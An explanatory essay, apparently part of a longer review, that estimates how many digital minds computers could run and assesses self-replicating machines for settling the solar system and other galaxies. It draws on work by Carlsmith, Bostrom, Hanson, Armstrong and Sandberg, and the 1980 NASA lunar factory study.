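Computer speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith (*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, 2020) finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 per cent.

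The range comes mainly from multiplying two uncertain numbers. About 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, but gave those estimates less weight. He warns that little of this evidence is conclusive.

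Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI. The chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts with its share of networking and cooling. A data centre with a one-gigawatt power supply could therefore run about 500,000 of them. Programs rarely keep a chip fully busy, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of its top speed:

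500,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second

The number of minds this could run depends almost entirely on how much of the brain's detail matters. The last three rows below use Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulations.

| What each mind requires | Operations a second | Minds at natural speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low figure | 10¹³ | 50 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 500,000 |
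| Carlsmith's high figure | 10¹⁷ | 5,000 |
| Emulation with simple neurons | 10¹⁸ | 500 |
| Emulation with detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | none; one at a twentieth of natural speed |
| Emulation that tracks proteins | 10²⁶ | none; one at 1/200,000 of natural speed |

Memory further limits how many emulations the data centre can run. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation with simple neurons needs 8,000 terabytes. Each chip has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory, so the whole data centre has 144,000 terabytes, enough for 18 such emulations instead of 500. Using another method, Schons estimates that a simple human-scale model needs about 20,000 chips, so the data centre could run 25.

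Thousands of copies of a trained AI system can share one stored set of numbers, while emulations of different people would each need their own. The same building might therefore run half a million trained minds but only a couple of dozen emulated ones. This is a strong reason to expect most digital minds to be trained AI systems, at least at first.

These numbers measure only how much arithmetic is available. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than Carlsmith's high figure, but nobody thought it had a mind. A mind also needs the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. Even a program that could do everything a person does might not be conscious.

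### Computers the size of sugar cubes and planets

Estimates based on MNT are far larger. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) cites Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its power supply and cooling, that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. He also cites a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the planetary-mass computer could run at least 10²⁵ minds. He offers the computer figures as lower bounds because they assume only mechanisms that scientists already understand. Building Drexler's computer would still require a nanofactory.

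In *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, Bostrom multiplied 10²⁵ minds per star by the 10¹³ or so stars in the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. If each mind lived for a century, 10³⁸ possible lives would be lost for every century of delay in settling those stars. With ten billion biological humans per star, the number falls to 10²³. Most of the difference comes from assuming that people can live as programs, rather than from what their computers are made of.

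The sugar-cube-sized computer's top speed would be close to that of the whole one-gigawatt data centre, although an instruction and a floating-point operation aren't quite equivalent. Drexler calculated that his computers could perform about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. At that speed, the sugar-cube-sized computer would therefore use about 100 kilowatts, which is the amount of heat that *Nanosystems* claims its cooling system could remove from a cubic centimetre. Today's data centre performs about 1.25 × 10¹² operations per joule, so Drexler's design is roughly 8,000 times as efficient.

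The planet-sized computer's speed comes mostly from its energy supply, and much less from its efficiency. At 10¹⁶ operations per joule, 10⁴² operations a second would take 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. The computer would be about 10²¹ times as fast as the data centre, with a factor of 10¹⁷ coming from extra energy and about 10⁴ from greater efficiency. Conventional chips supplied with that much power could still perform about 10³⁸ operations a second. At Carlsmith's central figure, this is enough for 10²³ minds, more than ten trillion times the number of people alive now. Collecting that much sunlight would require vast amounts of machinery in space, but it would not have to be built from nanoscale parts.

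### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. A bit is a single 0 or 1. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The information about which state it was in can't simply vanish, and it leaves the computer as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the heat must be at least

E = k_B·T·ln 2

per erased bit, where k_B·T is the same measure of thermal energy as in the calculation for Drexler's arm, and ln 2 is about 0.69. In a warm room this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

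The limit also gives a rough ceiling on the computing power needed to imitate a brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If imitating each erasure takes no more than one floating-point operation, a computer would need at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks the real requirement is unlikely to exceed a limit of this kind, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

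Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. A Blackwell Ultra uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is a guess, the minimum would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 200,000 times less. Most of the excess goes into charging wires and switching transistors firmly enough to avoid errors.

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips made with today's type of transistor could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If so, conventional improvement would provide most of the 8,000-fold gain in Drexler's design, and a new technology would have to provide the remaining factor of about 40. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that MNT's contribution to efficiency would be modest.

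A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it doesn't erase anything. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it reduces two bits to one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate produces enough output to recover its input. A reversible computer would work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing the intermediate steps, leaving only the answer. The heat would then depend on friction or electrical resistance.

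Reversible computers don't require MNT, and engineers have already built electronic test circuits that recover some of the energy in their signals. But reversible computers save energy by working slowly. In a simple model, a device that runs ten times slower wastes a tenth as much energy on each operation, so matching the original throughput takes ten times as many devices. Nanofactories could help by making the extra devices cheap and small.

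Very fast minds are a stronger reason to want nanoscale computers. Neurons exchange signals over about a thousandth of a second. An emulation running a million times as fast would have to exchange them in a billionth of a second, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. The 20,000 chips in Schons's estimate wouldn't fit in a space that small, but a nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube would. If the emulation ran only a thousand times as fast, signals could travel up to 300 metres, so the computer could fill a large building if engineers could overcome the delays that slowed the Fudan model.

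### An economy of copies

Since 1994, the economist Robin Hanson has studied how emulations would affect an economy, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the fullest account. Training a human lawyer takes 25 years, and the next lawyer has to start from the beginning, but an employer could train one emulation and copy it a million times. A link that carries a trillion bits a second could transfer an emulation of 8,000 terabytes in about 18 hours.

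Hanson expects employers to copy mostly the best workers, so that fewer than a thousand people might supply nearly all the emulations. The copies would compete for jobs until their wages fell to about the cost of running them. Many would work a thousand times faster than people, and some would exist for only a few hours to finish a task. Humans couldn't earn a living by working, but those who owned property or shares could become very rich. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so.

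None of this requires MNT, but it does require much cheaper computing. Suppose the one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and lasts five years, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it then costs about $1.2 million an hour, or about $50,000 an hour for each of 25 emulations. To compete with a person who earns $50 an hour, an emulation would have to become a thousand times cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 that computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 4 to 6 years, which would give a thousandfold gain in 11 to 19 years. Progress may be slower now, especially in memory.

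A trained AI that needed only Carlsmith's central figure would already cost about $2.50 an hour on the same assumptions. This supports the objection in the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work. The brain didn't evolve to run on chips, and an exact copy includes much that an employer doesn't need, such as the circuits that control breathing.

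Hanson's economics might still apply to trained AI. Companies can already copy a trained system as often as they like, and competition would push its price towards the cost of computing. His monthly doubling is harder to accept, because Binder estimates that today's industrial methods allow about one doubling a year. MNT might make Hanson's growth rate possible, but copied workers would transform the economy even at the slower rate.

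### Would any of them be conscious?

Bostrom's figures for possible lives matter much less if programs can't have experiences. *Are you in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2016) assumes that they can, on the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on whether it is made of living tissue. Philosophers call this view substrate independence.

David Chalmers supports it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible. John Searle disagrees, and thinks that experience could gradually disappear while the body kept talking. He argues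 that a program only manipulates symbols, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

Chalmers's argument is persuasive for chips that replace neurons one for one, but it supports consciousness in ordinary computers less directly. A data centre has no separate part for each neuron and reuses the same circuits to calculate the neurons' activity in turn. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. A conventional computer would therefore have almost none, even while running a perfect brain emulation, but a machine wired like a brain might have a great deal. Many neuroscientists reject the theory. If it is right, the choice of hardware matters morally, though engineers could probably build brain-like circuits with ordinary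 chip-making methods.

Asking the systems wouldn't settle the question. A trained AI learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce the same descriptions without having any feelings. An accurate emulation's reports would be more convincing because they would have the same kinds of internal causes as a person's. This is an advantage of emulation, although the LessWrong memo that judges the technology a poor investment leaves moral status out of its assessment.

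### Moral claims and votes

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider what people would owe conscious digital minds. Some might be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. They could need few resources to run, live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, or feel more intense pleasure than people do. If resources should go wherever they produce the most well-being, humans might then have a duty to give up nearly all of theirs.

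Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. The super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing compared with getting everything, and humans could still do well, since 0.01 per cent of an economy that had grown 10,000-fold would equal everything they have today. Someone who thinks that people have a right to what they own, or who doubts that well-being adds up across separate minds, won't accept a duty to give super-beneficiaries resources. The compromise may still appeal to people who are unsure which view is right, because each side gives up so little.

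Digital minds would make political equality harder to preserve. If every digital mind had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could win an election by copying supporters. A democracy would have to limit copying, deny some minds a vote or count votes differently. If digital minds were conscious, denying all of them a vote would be a serious injustice, and it might affect far more minds than there are humans.

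This problem could arise long before anyone builds a sugar-cube computer. At Carlsmith's central figure, about 310 one-gigawatt data centres could run as many minds as there were voters in the 2024 American presidential election. The data centres would use more than half as much electricity as the United States does now. Their owners could decide what most of the new voters wanted.

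## Settling space with self-copying machines

The largest estimates of how many digital minds could exist assume that somebody will build solar collectors around the Sun and then around other stars. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how people might do both. They assume that people will eventually be able to imitate anything found in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

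### From Mercury to other galaxies

The project starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and a launcher that throws material into space, where machines turn it into thin mirrors orbiting the Sun. The mirrors collect sunlight and beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of this energy goes to lifting material, half the material is suitable for mirrors, and each batch takes five years to process.

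On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in five years to build nearly 700 more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. Even if processing took 20 years instead of five, the job would take only about a century. The finished swarm would intercept most of the Sun's output, which is nearly 20 trillion times the power that humanity uses now.

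The swarm would then power launchers, such as long tracks of electromagnets, that fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator and a rocket for slowing down. On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds another swarm and launches probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three rounds of launches would send probes to nearly every star that anyone could ever reach.

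Braking is the expensive part. The probe's mass at launch, m₀, depends on the replicator's mass, m₁, through the relativistic rocket equation

v = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

where v is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. The launch mass rises exponentially with v. A fission rocket's exhaust moves at about 4 per cent of the speed of light, so stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light takes a probe of about 31 tonnes. Stopping it from 80 per cent would take 32 million tonnes.

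The table compares a 30-gram replicator with a 500-tonne one. The launch times assume that the whole swarm powers the launchers and that half of its energy reaches the probes.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probe mass, 30-gram replicator | Launch time | Probe mass, 500-tonne replicator | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 580 million tonnes | 938 years |
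| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 250 million tonnes | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5 kilograms | 2.3 hours | 83,000 tonnes | 4,390 years |

### What a heavier replicator changes

Molecular nanotechnology affects the calculation only through the choice of replicator. The smallest design Armstrong and Sandberg cite is a microscopic assembler by Freitas and Merkle, with a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg use it only as a lower limit because they know of no way to build it. For their own replicator, they chose a mass of 30 grams by comparison with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

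But an acorn has soil, air and water to work with, while the replicator would have to start on bare rock with its own AI, arms and solar collectors. Conventional machinery is very unlikely to fit into 30 grams, so the light design needs either MNT or engineered organisms far beyond today's.

The 500-tonne replicator is the payload of an interstellar probe that Freitas designed in 1980. It takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. It weighs about 17 million times as much as the light one, so it needs proportionally more braking fuel and launch energy. But it can travel just as fast, and speed determines how many galaxies a probe can reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. By a rough estimate, a delay of 11,400 years would lose fewer than one in 100,000 of the galaxies in the fusion row.

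Slow copying would not matter much either. Growing from 500 tonnes to a full swarm takes about 58 doublings, or 29,000 years at the heavy design's pace, while a probe travelling at half the speed of light would need five million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

On the paper's figures, extra mass therefore only increases the resources needed and causes delay. The heavy fission probes would also need more than 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium-235 between them, while Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury has about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so Mercury could fuel all the light probes but only about 40 heavy ones. A civilisation could still send those 40 to nearby galaxies and mine billions of planets there, but the delay would put some of the furthest galaxies out of its reach.

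Settling only the Milky Way would be much easier, because probes could travel more slowly. A 500-tonne replicator that uses a fusion rocket to stop from a tenth of the speed of light needs a launch mass of only about 1,640 tonnes. In about five weeks, the swarm could supply enough energy to launch one to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, and the probes could cross the galaxy in about a million years. Older estimates in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) range from 4 million to 300 million years, which is still short compared with the galaxy's age.

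### NASA's factory on the Moon

All of this assumes that a machine can copy itself without MNT. The most detailed argument that it can is in the report of a study NASA sponsored in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and grow.

Robots would melt lunar soil into a paved disc 120 metres across. Others would dig up more soil and take it to chemical plants, which would use acid to extract the metals. A casting robot would pour the metal into plaster moulds, lasers would finish the parts, and more robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

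The factory would make its own mass in one working year, about as fast as Binder expects automated industry to double on Earth. If each factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 in the tenth working year. Ten working years would take 20 calendar years, presumably because the factories would stop for the two-week lunar night. The study also gives a much higher figure of about 12,000, which assumes that all existing factories cooperate on each new one.

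### Making every part

A factory can copy itself only if it can make every part it contains, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. Engineers call this ability closure. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making them requires, on average, one new kind for every two. The 500 new kinds then require another 250, and so on, until the list ends at 2,000. If each kind required, on average, one new kind or more, the list would never end.

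Human industry as a whole has closure, because people make all their machines with other machines. Nobody knows how small a closed set of machines could be. Studies from around 1980 estimated that factories in space could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The rest, known as "vitamins", would come from Earth and might include computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A factory would also have to process much more lunar soil to get all of its raw materials than to get most of them. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume estimates that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product would supply more than 90 per cent of the material. Supplying all of it would take 45 kilograms of soil if the factory used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry.

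The NASA team argued that closure was achievable in principle, but did not prove it for their design. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed has about a million parts, and that checking them all would probably take tens of thousands of hours. It assigns chipmaking to a separate plant, with a mass allowance of seven tonnes. Today, a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than the whole seed. A replicator could use simpler chips, but even those require very pure materials and many specialised tools.

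Engineers have proposed ways around this. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) suggests sending simple machines to the Moon and letting industry there develop until it can make its own electronics. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes building replicators with mechanical controls instead of electronics and sending enough vitamins (parts they can't make themselves) from Earth for 3,000 of them.

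Either approach could work in the solar system, including for a swarm around the Sun, because Earth can send more vitamins (parts the machines can't make themselves). A probe at another star can't be resupplied, and 3,000 copies amount to fewer than 12 doublings. Interstellar settlement therefore needs complete closure.

No machine has come close to complete closure. The NASA team proposed a test in four stages:

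1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts.
2. It also assembles other useful products.
3. It makes all the parts from metal bars and sheets.
4. It starts from ordinary soil and ore.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, found that existing self-copying hardware only joined prefabricated parts, which is roughly the first stage of self-replication. They estimate that a small probe using near-term technology could copy about 70 per cent of its own mass if it brought its chips with it. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is more optimistic and calls self-replication a near-term capability. But the hardest stages have not been achieved, and success at the first is little evidence that they will be.

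### Dust, decay and long voyages

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms hits with the energy of a grenade. To expect one probe to arrive, the number to launch is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous specks in each unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. If space held ten times as many specks, R would be 31¹⁰, or more than 700 trillion.

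They also assume that each light probe can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. But a rod that thin would have to be 18 kilometres long to hold 35 tonnes of uranium. A thicker probe would hit more dust, though a heavy one could carry a shield. Travelling more slowly would also help, because at a tenth of the speed of light each speck would hit with about a thousandth as much energy.

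The paper does not account for the decay of fuel during the journey. Its fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so almost none would be left on arrival. Deuterium and helium-3 are stable and release a similar amount of energy, but they are harder to ignite. Uranium-235 would last long enough to reach nearby galaxies, but after a billion years only 37 per cent of it would remain. Nobody knows how to store kilograms of antimatter.

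The rest of the probe also has to last. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have worked for more than 45 years, about a hundred-thousandth of the travel time to Andromeda. Cosmic rays would damage chips and stored data throughout the voyage. A 500-tonne replicator could carry shielding and spare parts that a 30-gram one could not. The launch-energy figures don't include this advantage.

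The launcher is also largely undesigned. A track that accelerated probes to half the speed of light at a thousand times Earth's gravity would be more than nine times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could push probes without a track, but nobody has tested them on anything like this scale. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) considers using pulsars, which are dense, rapidly spinning dead stars, but people would have to travel to a pulsar before they could use it.

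### Copying errors and the silent sky

A machine with slightly inaccurate parts may make a slightly worse copy. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors would build up until the copies stopped working, so self-copying probes would never spread far from home. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan may also face this problem. It has only two or three rounds of launches, but between launches the replicators must double dozens of times to build each swarm.

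Engineers could limit the damage by building every machine from a checked master copy of the design and measuring parts against something that doesn't drift, such as a wavelength of light. The long history of bacteria shows that reproduction doesn't inevitably lead to breakdown. Bacteria survive partly because natural selection removes the failures, but selection also changes their design.

*SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on extraterrestrial intelligence, describes one reply to the worry about mutation: a highly successful mutant would replace its predecessors and keep spreading. The expansion might then continue without serving its makers' purpose. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites a related warning from Carl Sagan and William Newman that uncontrolled replicators could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy.

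The lack of any sign of alien probes is a more general reason for doubt. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Either civilisations able to send them are extremely rare, or they choose not to, or the probes are here and hidden, or the engineering is much harder than it looks. Armstrong and Sandberg think a technical barrier would have to stop every species. This makes the engineering explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because all species face the same physics.

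The case for a vast future without MNT is therefore strongest for the solar system. Building a swarm around the Sun requires no long voyages, and people on Earth could supply the chips and fix mistakes. Even with conventional chips, the swarm could power a huge number of digital minds. Settling the Milky Way would also require a replicator that can make all of its own parts and still works after thousands of years or more in space. Nothing known rules out a 500-tonne replicator of this kind, but nobody has designed one in enough detail to check whether it would work.
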